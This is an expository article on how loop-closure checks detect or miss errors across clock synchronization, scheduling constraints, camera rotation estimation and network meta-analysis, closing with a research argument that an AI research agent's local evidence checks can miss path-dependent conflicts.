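### How large a surplus should raise an alarm

If every measurement has some error, almost no loop closes exactly. If the errors are independent, with an average of zero and a standard deviation (typical size) of σ, their variances add, so the surplus around a loop of k edges has variance kσ² and standard deviation σ√k. The errors partly cancel, so a loop of 100 edges is only ten times as noisy as a single edge.

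The alarm threshold should grow at the same rate. With σ = 1 microsecond, a threshold of three standard deviations is 5.2 microseconds for a triangle and 9.5 for a loop of ten edges. The surplus of 3 in the example is below the triangle threshold. If the errors follow a normal distribution, about one triangle in twelve has a surplus at least that large by chance.

More loops also mean more false alarms. A normally distributed error exceeds three standard deviations 0.27% of the time. Ten clocks that all compare themselves with one another have 36 independent loops, so they would produce about one false alarm in every ten rounds of checks, or one every ten seconds if they ran a round every second. Raising the threshold to five standard deviations cuts this to about one every 13 hours, but then a triangle has to be off by 8.7 microseconds before the check flags it.

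A single error in exact labels such as "same" and "opposite" shows up equally well in a loop of any length, but errors in noisy measurements are easier to detect in short loops. An error of 8 microseconds on one link stands out in a triangle but is too small to distinguish from the noise in a ten-edge loop. A spanning-forest check on noisy data should therefore use a tree that keeps the loops short.

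Taking more measurements also helps, because averaging shrinks the random errors. It doesn't shrink a constant bias, such as one caused by a cable route that is always slower in one direction. When biases point the same way around a loop, their sum grows in proportion to k, so it eventually exceeds the noise.

Loops also improve the estimates. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) shows that least squares is unbiased up to a shift common to all clocks, and relates its error to *effective resistance*. If each link is replaced by a resistor whose resistance is the variance of the link's measurement, the variance of the fitted offset between two clocks equals the effective resistance between them. In a triangle with σ = 1, the direct link between two clocks has resistance 1 and the detour through the third clock has resistance 2. In parallel they have resistance 2/3, so adding the third clock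 reduces the variance by a third.

In a tree, only one path connects any two clocks, and according to *Fundamentals of Large Sensor Networks* the worst variance grows in proportion to the tree's diameter. If clocks are placed at random over a flat area and each has enough range to keep the network connected, the variance stays bounded no matter how many clocks there are.

### Huygens

Geng and colleagues built this correction into Huygens, a software system for data centres. NTP, the usual internet protocol for synchronising clocks, is accurate only to milliseconds (thousandths of a second). Systems accurate to tens or hundreds of nanoseconds (billionths of a second) needed special hardware throughout the network.

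Huygens first removes bad measurements. Most of the error comes from messages waiting in network queues, so a server sends its test messages, or *probes*, in pairs separated by a short, known gap. If the gap is nearly the same on arrival, the probes probably didn't wait, and Huygens keeps the pair. Otherwise it discards the pair.

The remaining probes put bounds on the offset between two clocks. If a probe leaves A at time 0 on A's clock and reaches B at time 5 on B's clock, B's clock can be at most 5 ahead of A's, because otherwise the probe would have arrived before it left. Probes from B to A give a lower bound. Some time stamps are wrong by tens or hundreds of nanoseconds, which makes a few bounds too tight. Huygens filters these out with a support vector machine, a standard method for finding the boundary between two groups of points.

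In the third step, the loop correction, Huygens spreads the surpluses over the links. Each server probes 10 to 20 others, whatever the size of the network. A blog review of the paper, *Exploiting a Natural Network Effect for Scalable, Finegrained Clock Synchronization*, retells an example with offsets of +20, −15 and +5 around a triangle, where the first should have been +10. These sum to a surplus of 10. The correction changes the first offset to 16.7, which is closer to the true value, but it also shifts the other two, which were right, by 3.3 each.

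Probing many servers reduces this damage. When all links are equally reliable, the share of a single link's error that remains in the least-squares estimate of the offset between its ends equals the effective resistance between them. The share is 2/3 in a triangle, but only 2/n among n servers that all probe one another. With ten servers, the error of 10 would shrink to 2. Spreading the error across links still works better for many small errors than for one gross error. Gross errors are a bigger problem for cameras, whose rotations also don't simply add.

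Geng and colleagues report that filtering and bounds bring the clocks to within 100 nanoseconds, and that the complete system reaches a few tens of nanoseconds under varying network loads. The loops therefore improve accuracy by a factor of a few, after filtering and bounds have already improved it by much more.

Measuring such small errors requires a pair of clocks with a known offset. The researchers used a circuit board with several network ports and a single clock, and connected a virtual machine to each of two ports. The shared clock made the machines' true offset zero, but they could synchronise only through other servers. Huygens's estimate of the offset was wrong by 13.4 nanoseconds on average, and by no more than 30.2 nanoseconds in 99% of cases. In other tests the error fell as each server probed more partners, as the resistance rule predicts.

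Nezha, a later protocol, uses Huygens to synchronize its clocks. Several of the researchers who developed Huygens also founded a company, Clockwork, which has attracted interest from financial firms. Markets Media's *clock synchronization is critical in cloud migration* dates the company to 2018. Clockwork advertises an accuracy of 5 to 10 nanoseconds when hardware timestamps the messages, and of hundreds of nanoseconds to a few microseconds when software does. Huygens is closed source, so outsiders can't repeat the tests on it.

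### Errors that cancel around every loop

Suppose B's clock is truly 19 microseconds ahead of A's, and C's is 14 ahead of B's and 33 ahead of A's. The measurements are perfect except that C adds 7 microseconds to every time stamp it records. C then appears 21 ahead of B and 40 ahead of A, but the residual around the loop is still 19 + 21 − 40 = 0. Any loop through C enters it once and leaves it once, so the 7 appears once with each sign and cancels. Testing more loops therefore won't reveal the error, whatever the size of the network.

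In a connected network of n clocks and m links, with one measurement per link, loop checks test m − n + 1 independent combinations of the measurements. They cannot detect errors in the remaining n − 1 dimensions, because those errors look exactly like clock offsets. For example, if ten clocks are all compared with one another, there are 45 measurements, and loop checks miss errors in 9 of the 45 dimensions. A tree has no loops, so loop checks cannot detect any of its measurement errors.

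*Fundamentals of Large Sensor Networks* reports that when nothing is known about message delays, any choice of clock offsets fits all the time stamps, no matter how many messages are sent. For example, apparent trips of 50 and 10 microseconds fit an offset of 20 with delays of 30 each way, but they fit an offset of 0 with delays of 50 and 10 just as well. Requiring every message to arrive after it is sent narrows the offset only to between −10 and 50. Loop checks on clocks can detect errors only because the formula for each pair assumes equal delays in both directions, and that assumption can fail in ways that don't cancel around the loop.

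An attacker can exploit the assumption that messages take equally long in both directions. Finkenzeller and colleagues delayed the messages from one computer to another by 500 microseconds, but not the replies. This made the second clock wrong by 250 microseconds, while the Precision Time Protocol reported an offset of zero. The researchers could see the error only because they compared the two clocks directly with an oscilloscope.

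Their remedy, PTPsec, uses a second path between the computers. One message goes out on the first path and returns on the second, and another makes the same circuit in reverse. The same clock times both circuits, so the offset between the clocks doesn't affect the result, and any difference comes from the paths. During the attack the difference was 500 microseconds, and the protocol could correct for it. But if the attacker slows outgoing messages equally on both paths, the two circuits take equally long. Finkenzeller and colleagues therefore require at least one path with equal delays in both directions, which timing the circuits can't verify.

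A group of clocks can also share an error. The US standards institute NIST gives out the time over the internet from several sites. On 6 December 2025, the atomic clock behind all the time servers at its Gaithersburg site jumped by about 10 milliseconds. *Atomic time source failure at NIST Gaithersburg campus* (Sherman, 2025) reports that one server detected the jump and suspended its service, and another had shut down for an unexplained reason. The others kept giving out the wrong time because the error was too small to trigger their automatic safeguard.

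Servers that followed the same faulty clock would have agreed with one another, so the offsets around any loop of them would have summed to zero. The offsets around loops that included NIST's independent, unaffected servers in Colorado would also have summed to zero, because the error in the Gaithersburg clocks would have cancelled. A single offset of 10 milliseconds between the two sites reveals the fault, because both should show the official time. Recognizing this requires knowing what the clocks should show, which measured differences alone cannot establish.

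Engineers therefore treat agreement and correctness as separate requirements. *Firefly*, by Google's Dalal and Li (2026), describes a system in which network cards each compare their time with a random selection of others until they all agree to within 10 nanoseconds. A separate process synchronizes the group to Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), the international standard. Financial exchanges need both, because fairness between traders depends on the order of events inside the exchange, and regulators require time stamps within 100 microseconds of UTC.

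### Deadlines and negative cycles

An offset is an equation, but many agreements about time only set limits, such as "B at least three days after A". Dechter, Meiri and Pearl (1991), in *Temporal constraint networks*, put every such limit into the form

X(j) − X(i) ≤ w

where X(i) and X(j) are the times of two events. The limit becomes an arrow from i to j with weight w. "B at least three days after A" says that A − B ≤ −3, so it is an arrow from B to A with weight −3. **A set of limits has a solution exactly when no directed cycle has a negative total weight.** Dechter and colleagues credit this theorem to earlier work by Shostak, Liao and Wong, and Leiserson and Saxe.

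The proof resembles that of the loop theorem. If the limits around a cycle all hold, adding them cancels all the event times on the left and leaves 0 ≤ total weight, which is false for a negative cycle. If there is no negative cycle, every event has a shortest distance from a common starting point. The distance to j can't exceed the distance to i plus the weight of the arrow from i to j, because otherwise the route through i would be shorter. This is the limit on i and j, so setting each event's time to its distance gives a valid schedule.

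For example, a builder, an inspector and a tenant make three separate agreements:

- The inspector visits at least 3 days after the builder finishes the repair. (Arrow from visit to repair, weight −3.)
- The tenant moves in at least 4 days after the visit. (Arrow from move-in to visit, weight −4.)
- The tenant moves in at most 5 days after the repair. (Arrow from repair to move-in, weight 5.)

Any two of these constraints can hold together, but all three form a cycle of weight 5 − 4 − 3 = −2, so the plan is two days short.

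The Bellman–Ford algorithm, a standard method for shortest paths, finds this without listing cycles. It starts every event at 0 and goes through the arrows repeatedly. Whenever an event's value exceeds what an arrow allows, the algorithm lowers it to the limit. Taking the arrows in the order move-in to visit, visit to repair, repair to move-in gives these values:

| Pass | Visit | Repair | Move-in |
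|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −4 | −7 | −2 |
| 2 | −6 | −9 | −4 |
| 3 | −8 | −11 | −6 |

Without a negative cycle, a shortest path among three events has at most two arrows, so the values would settle within two passes. A change in the third pass therefore proves that a negative cycle exists. To find it, the algorithm records which arrow last lowered each value and follows these arrows backwards.

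If the tenant can wait 7 days instead of 5, the first pass gives −4, −7 and 0, and the second pass changes nothing. Counting from the repair, the schedule is repair on day 0, visit on day 3 and move-in on day 7. Only the differences between the dates matter, so the whole schedule can still move earlier or later. Dechter and colleagues add a special event, "the beginning of the world", as the reference point for fixed dates, much as UTC is the reference for clocks.

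Limits take more work to check than equations. Bellman–Ford needs up to one pass over all the arrows for each event, while the spanning-forest check tests each remaining edge only once. With limits, that single test can miss a contradiction. Suppose a contract must end between 0 and 10 days after it starts. One chain of agreements through the accountant implies that it ends after exactly 2 days, and another through the lawyer implies exactly 8. Each chain is compatible with the contract's range, so both loops pass, but the loop through the accountant and the lawyer fails. If two loops of equations close, their combination must also close, but loops that share a range can each pass with a different value from that range.

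The same test works for clocks whose errors have a fixed maximum. If each measurement in the first triangle can be wrong by up to 1 microsecond, the surplus of 3 is just possible, with every error at its limit. If the maximum is 0.9, the limits contain a negative cycle. The total allowed error grows in proportion to the length of the loop, so on long loops this test accepts much larger surpluses than a threshold that grows with the square root of the length.

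Timing limits are harder still to check when they include alternatives. In an example from Dechter and colleagues, John goes to work by car in 30 to 40 minutes or by bus in at least 60, and Fred goes by car in 20 to 30 minutes or in a carpool in 40 to 50. John left home between 7:10 and 7:20, Fred arrived between 8:00 and 8:10, and John arrived 10 to 20 minutes after Fred left home. John cannot have taken the bus if Fred took the carpool. Fred would have left by 7:30, so John must have arrived by 7:50, but the bus would have brought him in at 8:10 at the earliest. Each combination of choices is a separate set of limits to test, and ten either-or choices can produce 1,024 combinations.

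## Camera orientations and the search for the faulty link

To build a 3D model of a building from ordinary photographs, software has to work out where each camera stood and which way it pointed. It usually begins by comparing the photographs two at a time. Some of these comparisons are wildly wrong. Least squares would spread their errors over the good measurements, as it does with clock offsets, so the software has to find the bad comparisons and remove them.

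Engineers call the technique *structure from motion*. Enqvist, Kahl and Olsson (2011), in *Non-Sequential Structure from Motion*, divide the work roughly as follows:

1. Find distinctive points in each photograph, such as corners, and match them between pairs of photographs.
2. For each pair, estimate how one camera was turned relative to the other. The software tries many small random samples of the matches and keeps the geometry that the most matches fit.
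3. Remove the relative rotations that have large errors.
4. Estimate one orientation per camera from the rotations that remain.
5. Compute the camera positions and the 3D points, then refine everything together.

The second step includes an edge check, in which the software drops a pair of photographs unless more than ten matches fit a single geometry. Repeated structures can pass this check. If two sides of a building have identical windows, the corners of a window on one side match those of a window on the other, and the matches fit a single geometry even though the cameras photographed different walls. In one pair of photographs of a road roller, 28 matches fit a plausible but false geometry. In a set of castle photographs, BUNDLER, a leading program at the time, confused the front with the back and produced an incomplete, false model.

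The loop checks in this step use rotations because two photographs give the direction from one camera to the other but not the distance. When the cameras are close together, even the direction becomes unreliable, but the estimated rotation stayed accurate in simulations by Enqvist and colleagues.

### One orientation per camera

The orientation of camera i is the frame h(i) of the loop theorem, and a perfect measurement between cameras i and j would equal h(j) ∘ h(i)⁻¹. *Group synchronization* is the task of estimating the frames when the measurements are noisy or partly wrong. The solution is never unique, because turning all the cameras together leaves every relative rotation unchanged. A *group* is a set of operations that can be chained and undone, such as rotations, shifts or reorderings of a list. *Improved Computational Lower Bound of Estimation for Multi-Frequency Group Synchronization*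 (2026) lists other uses of group synchronization, including clock synchronization and finding the orientations of molecules in electron microscope images.

Clock offsets can be added in any order, but the result of combining rotations in three dimensions depends on their order. Suppose a camera points north. A quarter turn to the left about the vertical axis points it west, and a quarter turn about the east–west axis then rolls it onto its side, still pointing west. If the turn about the east–west axis comes first and tips the camera upwards, the camera points at the sky, and still does after the turn about the vertical axis. Software must therefore compose the rotations around a loop in the order of travel.

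The starting camera affects the result, but not its size. Let H be the holonomy of a loop that starts at camera 1 and goes to camera 2 first, and let g be the rotation measured from camera 1 to camera 2. Starting at camera 2 instead gives

H′ = g ∘ H ∘ g⁻¹

H′ is the same turn as H, described in camera 2's coordinates. If H is a turn of 20 degrees about camera 1's vertical axis, H′ is also a turn of 20 degrees, but perhaps about camera 2's horizontal axis. Reversing the direction of travel around the loop doesn't change the angle either, so the angle can serve as the loop error.

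### How overlapping loops point to one edge

A single loop can't show which of its edges is wrong, but overlapping loops can. Suppose software has estimated the relative rotation between each pair of four cameras, A, B, C and D, and only the rotation between A and B is wrong. The triangles ABC and ABD, which share that edge, fail to close, while ACD and BCD close.

| Edge | Triangles that contain it | Triangles that fail |
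|---|---|---|
| A–B | ABC, ABD | 2 of 2 |
| A–C | ABC, ACD | 1 of 2 |
| A–D | ABD, ACD | 1 of 2 |
| B–C | ABC, BCD | 1 of 2 |
| B–D | ABD, BCD | 1 of 2 |
| C–D | ACD, BCD | 0 of 2 |

More cameras widen the gap between the bad edge and the others. If every pair among ten cameras has a measurement and only one edge is bad, all eight triangles containing that edge fail. An edge that shares a camera with it has only one failing triangle out of eight, and the other edges have none.

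Counting failed triangles can't locate the bad edges if C–D is also wrong. Each triangle then contains exactly one bad edge, so all four fail and every edge scores two out of two. The longer loop A–C–B–D–A avoids both bad edges and closes, which clears its four edges. Methods for finding bad edges differ mainly in which loops they use and how they weigh them.

### Inferring bad edges from a sample of loops

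Zach, Klopschitz and Pollefeys (2010), in *Disambiguating Visual Relations Using Loop Constraints*, treat the loop errors as indirect evidence about the edges. Their method has three stages:

1. Collect many loops and compute the error of each.
2. Give every edge an unknown label x, which is 1 if the edge is good and 0 if it is bad.
3. Search for the labels that best explain all the loop errors together.

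Lerman and Shi (2019), in *Robust Group Synchronization via Cycle-Edge Message Passing*, write the last stage as maximizing a product with one factor per loop. Each factor is the probability of the labels on that loop's edges, given the loop's error. In the four-camera example without noise, two triangles close, and together they contain every edge except A–B. Unless bad edges happen to cancel, the only labelling that fits marks A–B as bad and the rest as good. With noise, a small loop error makes it more likely, but not certain, that the loop's edges are good.

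The search is hard because n edges have 2ⁿ possible labellings. Zach and colleagues use two approximations: a linear program that lets the labels take values between 0 and 1, and *belief propagation*, which repeatedly updates the probabilities for edges and loops from one another. Belief propagation is exact when the dependencies between edges and loops form a tree, but here the loops share edges, and Lerman and Shi point out that it is then not guaranteed to converge or give the right answer.

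The method also uses only loops of up to six edges, to keep the calculation manageable. Such loops are too short for photographs taken during a walk around a building. If most correct pairs join neighbouring photographs, a false match between the front and the back may cause a contradiction only in loops that go halfway around the building.

Enqvist and colleagues test these longer loops with a version of the spanning-forest check that tolerates noise. They build the tree from the pairs with the most matches, then add each remaining edge if its loop error is below a threshold that grows with the square root of the loop's length, as for clocks. Since a bad edge in the tree can make good edges fail, the program also tries other trees and tests whether rejected edges fit after all. In a set of 99 street photographs, it first rejected 369 of 1,413 pairs, and this further search restored 198 of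 them.

The program kept 519 of 667 pairs for the castle and recovered the complete path around the building. It kept 148 of 214 pairs for the road roller. The researchers had no independent record of the true camera positions, so they judged these models by eye and by whether the path closed.

### Combining all loops with an eigenvector

Singer (2009), in *Angular Synchronization by Eigenvectors and Semidefinite Programming*, avoids choosing loops altogether. The method is easiest to follow for cameras that only turn in a plane, so that each orientation is a single angle. A complex number of length 1 can represent an angle, and multiplying two such numbers adds their angles. The method then works as follows:

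1. Build a table H with a row and a column for each camera. For every measured pair, enter the complex number for the measured angle between the two cameras. Enter 0 for the other pairs.
2. Start with a random complex number for each camera. Replace each camera's number with the sum of the values that its measured partners imply, rescale all the numbers together, and repeat until they settle. The result is the top eigenvector of H.
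3. Read off the angle of each camera's number and ignore its length.

The second step combines loops because applying H twice adds up all the two-step routes between two cameras. Routes made of good edges give the same angle and reinforce one another, while routes with random errors give scattered angles that mostly cancel. Applying H more times includes longer routes, and therefore longer loops.

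With 400 angles there are 79,800 pairs. If 10% of the measurements are good, those 7,980 add 7,980 to the total agreement with the true angles, while the 71,820 random ones add only about 268, the square root of their number. Singer shows that when every pair has a measurement and bad measurements are random, the method does better than chance once the share of good measurements exceeds 1/√n, where n is the number of angles. This threshold is 10% for 100 angles and 5% for 400.

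Estimates can be better than chance and still be far from the true angles. In Singer's test with 400 angles, the correlation between the estimated and true angles was only 0.28 at the threshold of 5% good measurements. It rose to 0.90 with 10% good measurements and 0.97 with 15%. If the errors are roughly bell-shaped, those two higher correlations correspond to typical errors of about 26 and 14 degrees.

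Least squares did much worse on bad data. A sparser test used 200 angles and about 3,000 measurements, 40% of them good. Least squares had a correlation of 0.05, compared with 0.84 for the eigenvector method and 0.89 for *semidefinite programming*, a slower method that keeps more of the original constraints.

For full 3D rotations, each entry of H becomes a 3 × 3 rotation matrix. The method takes the top three eigenvectors and replaces each camera's block with the nearest rotation. According to Lerman and Shi, such methods cannot recover rotations exactly when some measurements are random, even if all the others are perfect. The errors from the bad edges mostly cancel out, but the method never removes those edges from the calculation.

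### Estimating how wrong each edge is

Lerman and Shi estimate the *corruption level* of each edge, which is the angle between its measured rotation and the true one. Their method, cycle-edge message passing (CEMP), relies on the fact that **if every other edge on a loop is good, the loop error equals the corruption level of the remaining edge.** The good edges compose to the inverse of the remaining edge's true rotation, so only that edge's error is left.

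The software doesn't know in advance which loops have only good edges elsewhere, so it alternates between judging edges and judging loops. With triangles, the steps are:

1. Compute the error d(i,j,k) of every triangle, as a fraction of 180 degrees.
2. For each edge, take the average error of its triangles as a first estimate s(i,j) of its corruption.
3. When judging edge i–j, give the triangle through k the weight exp(−β(s(i,k) + s(j,k))). The weight is small if either of the other two edges looks bad.
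4. Replace s(i,j) with the weighted average of its triangle errors.
5. Increase β, which makes the weighting stricter, and return to step 3.

Suppose A–B in the four-camera example is wrong by 90 degrees. If β is 4, 8 and 16 in successive rounds, the estimates, converted back to degrees, are:

| Round | A–B | A–C, A–D, B–C and B–D | C–D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 90 | 45 | 0 |
| 1 | 90 | 10.7 | 0 |
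| 2 | 90 | 1.6 | 0 |
| 3 | 90 | 0.03 | 0 |

At the start, A–C is in one triangle with an error of 90 degrees and one with no error, so its estimated error is 45 degrees. The bad triangle contains A–B, which has a higher estimated error than any other edge, so that triangle's weight shrinks and the good triangle soon determines the estimate for A–C.

If fewer than 1/5 of each edge's triangles contain another bad edge, and the good measurements are exact, the estimates are guaranteed to converge to the true corruption levels. A variant that ignores triangles with suspicious edges, instead of giving them less weight, tolerates any share below 1/4. These results hold even if an adversary chooses the false rotations. If the good measurements have small errors, the estimates have errors of the same order.

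A limit of 1/4 of the triangles at each edge is stricter than a limit of 1/4 of all edges, because each triangle has two other edges that could be bad. If bad edges are scattered at random, an average edge reaches the limit when about 13% of all edges are bad, and the guarantee requires even the worst edge to meet the limit. The four-camera example far exceeds the limit, since half of A–C's triangles contain A–B, but the method still works. For a single bad edge in a complete graph, the guarantee begins at seven cameras.

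| Method | Assumed errors on bad edges | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Inference from sampled loops | A probability model for loop errors | None |
| Eigenvector, with all pairs measured | Random | Better than chance if the good share exceeds 1/√n, and increasingly accurate as n grows |
| CEMP with gradual weights | Any | Exact if bad triangles are below 1/5 for every edge |
| CEMP with a cutoff | Any | Exact if bad triangles are below 1/4 for every edge |
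| CEMP, either kind | Random | Exact with high probability for any bad share below 100%, given enough cameras |

Random errors are easier to handle because they are rarely consistent with one another, but how rarely depends on the group. Two random 3D rotations almost never cancel, whereas two wrong "same or opposite" labels on a triangle always do. *Recovery Theory for Projected Power Iterations in Permutation Synchronization* (2026) studies reorderings of a list, where a random replacement can be correct by chance. This happens half the time with two items and about once in 3.6 million with ten.

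CEMP estimates only the corruption levels. To get the orientations, software can propagate rotations along the tree with the least estimated corruption, or give the better edges more weight in the eigenvector method. Lerman and Shi prefer the weighted eigenvector when good measurements are noisy, because errors accumulate along a tree.

### Results on photographs with known orientations

In *Cycle-Sync*, Li, Shi and Lerman (2025) compared a descendant of CEMP with three other programs on 13 indoor and outdoor scenes for which laser scans supplied the true camera orientations. The table gives each program's mean rotation error, averaged over the scenes, and its error in its worst scene.

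| Program | Average error | Worst scene |
|---|---|---|
| Cycle-Sync | 0.62° | 3.39° |
| GLOMAP | 2.40° | 21.13° |
| Theia | 4.00° | 36.85° |
| LUD | 9.18° | 43.85° |

Cycle-Sync's advantage comes from avoiding very large errors. Theia was more accurate in seven of the 13 scenes, often with errors of around a tenth of a degree, but one scene accounts for about 70% of its average error. Accurate orientations also did not ensure a good 3D model. Building 3D points from Cycle-Sync's results failed in four scenes, including one where its mean rotation error was only 0.11 degrees.

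*ROVO* (2026) describes a system that tracks a drone's motion from its camera and has a fallback for when too few loops are usable. The system checks each edge on triangles through up to ten other images, then spreads orientations outwards from the best-connected image along edges that enough triangles support. If fewer than five of the sampled triangles pass, it instead propagates rotations along edges without this check and keeps all the edges for a later refinement. It also keeps all the edges if the median triangle error is above about 41 degrees, since loops can't single out the bad edges when most loops fail.

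Sparse graphs are a problem for all these methods. If a graph is a single ring, every edge is equally suspect. CEMP in its usual form needs triangles, and Li and colleagues warn that their method may do worse on graphs that lack well-shaped triangles.

### False matches that agree with one another

More loops don't help if the false measurements describe a consistent scene of their own. Li and colleagues simulated this for camera positions by taking the false measurements from a second, made-up arrangement of the cameras. Their method found the true arrangement until nearly half the measurements were false. At half, nothing in the measurements distinguishes the true arrangement from the made-up one.

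Duplicate structures in real scenes can cause a wrong reconstruction with far fewer false edges. Roberts, Sinha and colleagues, in *Structure from motion for scenes with large duplicate structures*, photographed a cup from all around. The cup looks the same after half a turn, so photographs from opposite sides matched as if the cameras had stood in the same place. Standard software put all the cameras on one side and did not reconstruct the back.

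A simplified version with 20 photographs, taken every 18 degrees, shows why. Each photograph correctly matches its two neighbours and falsely matches the photograph from the opposite side, with an apparent rotation of zero. This gives 20 true edges and 10 false ones. Going from photograph 1 to 2, across to 12, back to 11 and across to 1 gives 18 + 0 − 18 + 0 = 0, so the loop closes despite its two false edges. The shortest loop that fails goes halfway around the cup and returns along one false edge, with an error of 180 degrees. It has 11 edges, so a method that checks only loops of up to six edges cannot detect the error.

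Finding the long loop doesn't show which edges to remove. The correct model requires removing all 10 false edges, while the folded model requires removing only two true ones, at the points where the circle folds. A method that keeps as many edges as possible therefore folds the cup, even though only a third of the edges are false. Roberts and colleagues attribute the failure to the assumption that errors are independent, which makes ten related mistakes count as ten separate coincidences. They also criticize the method of Zach and colleagues for making this assumption.

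Their remedy is to use evidence from outside the loops. Two photographs of the same object usually share some background too, so a pair that matches on the object but not on its surroundings is suspect. For the cup, they also used the times the photographs were taken. With these cues, their program usually found the correct matches, even among many false ones.

Some duplicates don't violate any rotation loop. Enqvist and colleagues give the example of two identical, parallel billboards. If the software mistakes one for the other, it gets the distance between the cameras wrong but their relative rotation right, because the billboards face the same way. Every rotation loop through the false pair then closes, and the error can be detected only when the software computes positions.

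## Treatment comparisons and chains of evidence that depend on the route

A loop of medical trials can fail to close even when each trial's result is correct for its own patients, whereas a loop of camera rotations that fails to close by more than noise must contain at least one wrong measurement. Statisticians test for such failures when they combine trials of several drugs, and a recent theoretical paper applies the same reasoning to AI agents that chain evidence from different sources.

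Doctors often choose among many drugs, but a trial usually compares only two treatments. *Network meta-analysis* arranges the trials in a graph, with a node for each treatment and an edge between any two treatments that trials have compared. If some trials compared B with A and others compared C with A, subtracting the results gives an *indirect* estimate of how C compares with B. Trials of C against B give a *direct* estimate of the same difference, and the two estimates should agree.

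### The standard loop test

*NICE DSU Technical Support Document 4* (Dias, Welton and colleagues, 2011) illustrates the test with three HIV treatments. The outcome is whether the treatment suppresses the virus. Each result is the logarithm of an odds ratio (the odds of success with one treatment divided by the odds with the other), because log odds ratios add along a path.

| Comparison | Log odds ratio | Standard error |
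|---|---|---|
| B against A | 2.79 | 0.56 |
| C against A | 1.42 | 0.34 |
| C against B, direct | 0.47 | 0.10 |

The test has four steps:

1. Compute the indirect estimate of C against B, which is 1.42 − 2.79 = −1.37.
2. Subtract it from the direct estimate. The gap is 0.47 + 1.37 = 1.84.
3. Add the variances of all three results: 0.56² + 0.34² + 0.10² = 0.439. The square root, 0.66, is the standard error of the gap.
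4. Divide the gap by its standard error, which gives 2.78. If the evidence were consistent, a ratio this far from zero would occur about once in 200 times.

The odds of suppressing the virus are 1.6 times as high with C as with B according to the direct trials, but only a quarter as high according to the indirect evidence, so the two sources give conflicting answers about which drug is better.

The gap of 1.84 is the sum around the loop, so its size is the same whichever of the three comparisons is treated as direct. Turner, Band and colleagues (2023), in *A new approach to evaluating loop inconsistency in network meta-analysis*, therefore treat inconsistency as a property of a loop and apply their local test to the loop. Dias and colleagues count the possible inconsistencies as the number of comparisons minus the number of treatments plus one, which is the cycle rank of a connected graph.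 As with clocks, a discrepancy of a given size is harder to detect in a longer loop.

A trial that compares three treatments at once records one outcome for each group of patients, so the three differences between treatments always sum to zero around the triangle of treatments. Dias and colleagues suggest leaving these trials out when testing that triangle, because they cannot reveal a conflict and they make real conflicts harder to detect.

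### How correct trials can disagree

Dias and colleagues trace inconsistency to *effect modifiers*, characteristics that change how well a treatment works, such as the dose or the patient's medical history. If these differ between the comparisons in a loop, the direct and indirect estimates may disagree. For example, trials of B against C may enroll patients for whom A has already failed. In one conflict that Dias and colleagues describe, the direct and indirect trials had used different doses, and the conflict disappeared when analysts compared similar doses.

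Suppose B works 2 points better than A in older patients and no better in younger ones, while C works as well as A in everyone. The trial of A and B enrols only older patients and finds B better by 2 points. The trial of B and C enrols only younger patients and finds no difference. The trial of C and A also finds none. Adding the differences from A to B to C and back to A gives 2 + 0 + 0 = 2, although all three trials are correct.

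Searching for a faulty link works for cameras, but here it would lead analysts to discard good evidence. The mistake is in the nodes, because the network treats B as having a single effect when its effect depends on the patient's age. Separate networks for older and younger patients would have no contradiction.

Removing an outlier does not always help in practice either. *Comparative Effectiveness of Digital Exercise-Based Interventions for Improving Balance in Older Adults* (2026) reports a comparison with a direct estimate of 1.61 standard deviations and an indirect estimate of 0.19. All four trials behind the direct estimate found a large positive effect.

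### How often published networks are inconsistent

Song, Xiong and colleagues (2011), in *Inconsistency between direct and indirect comparisons of competing interventions*, found statistically significant conflicts in 16 of 112 networks (14%). Veroniki, Tsokani and colleagues (2021), in *Prevalence of evidence of inconsistency and its association with network structural characteristics*, later tested 201 networks, each as a whole, and also found conflicts in 14%. If every network were consistent, about 5% would fail the test by chance.

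The share that fails the test is not the share that is inconsistent, because the test misses some real conflicts. If x is the true share and the *power* is the probability of detecting a real conflict, then

14% = x × power + (1 − x) × 5%

The 2021 survey assumes a power between 50% and 80%, which puts x between 12% and 20%. But the power may be much lower. Veroniki, Mavridis and colleagues (2014), in *Characteristics of a loop of evidence that affect detection and estimation*, simulated a typical loop of eight trials with about 2,000 patients. When the direct and indirect odds ratios differed by 35%, the usual loop test detected the conflict only 14% of the time. With that power, the formula gives an x of about 100%. This is not a realistic estimate, because a test of a whole network differs from a test of one loop, but it shows how strongly x depends on the assumed power.

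Testing many loops doesn't establish whether a network's evidence is consistent. In one network of 12 treatments, analysts ran 133 loop tests on two outcomes and found six significant conflicts. They attributed these to chance, which would produce about seven at the 5% level. Dias and colleagues question this because many of the loops shared edges, leaving at most 62 independent tests.

### Conflicts that an average hides

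A common alternative to testing loops is to compare the direct estimate with an average of all the indirect ones. Tahmasebi, Davies and colleagues (2026) show how this can fail in *A Path‐Based Approach for Detecting and Assessing Inconsistency in Network Meta‐Analysis*. In their invented example, the direct estimate of the difference between two treatments is 2, while one indirect route gives 1 and another gives 3. The indirect estimates average 2, so the comparison shows no conflict.

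Their method compares every route separately, accounting for the edges that routes share. They applied it to ten diabetes treatments, with the change in HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, as the outcome. For metformin against placebo, the direct estimate of −1.15 agreed well with the pooled indirect estimate of −1.06 (p = 0.45). But estimates from the seven individual routes ranged from −0.32 to −1.46, and their path test found a significant conflict (p = 0.001).

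Comparing seven routes gives six independent tests. The network has 15 edges and 10 nodes, so its cycle rank is also six, and the path test covers every loop at once. The calculation assumes that all trials comparing the same two treatments estimate the same effect. Allowing the effect to vary from trial to trial would weaken the evidence of conflict.

### An agent that adds up evidence along a path

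Mishra (2026), in *Local verification cannot detect non-transportability*, replaces the treatments with *contexts*, such as a disease in a particular type of cell, or borrowers in one region during a recession. Two contexts have an edge if they share people or samples on which someone can measure the difference between them. An agent that knows a value in one context and needs it in another adds the measured differences along a path between the two. By the loop theorem, the answer is the same for every path exactly when the differences around every loop sum to zero.

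Mishra's argument concerns systems such as Medea, an AI agent for research on medical treatments. Medea checks whether its tools can represent the context in question, inspects intermediate results, and has a panel of models discuss conflicting evidence. In Mishra's model, each such check covers one context, or two or three overlapping contexts. Mishra claims that these checks all miss one kind of conflict, called *harmonic*.

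### Splitting the data into three parts

*Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) uses the *Hodge decomposition* to separate local from global conflict in rankings. The decomposition splits the data on the edges into a part that node values explain, a part due to conflicts in triangles, and a harmonic part that produces conflict only around longer loops.

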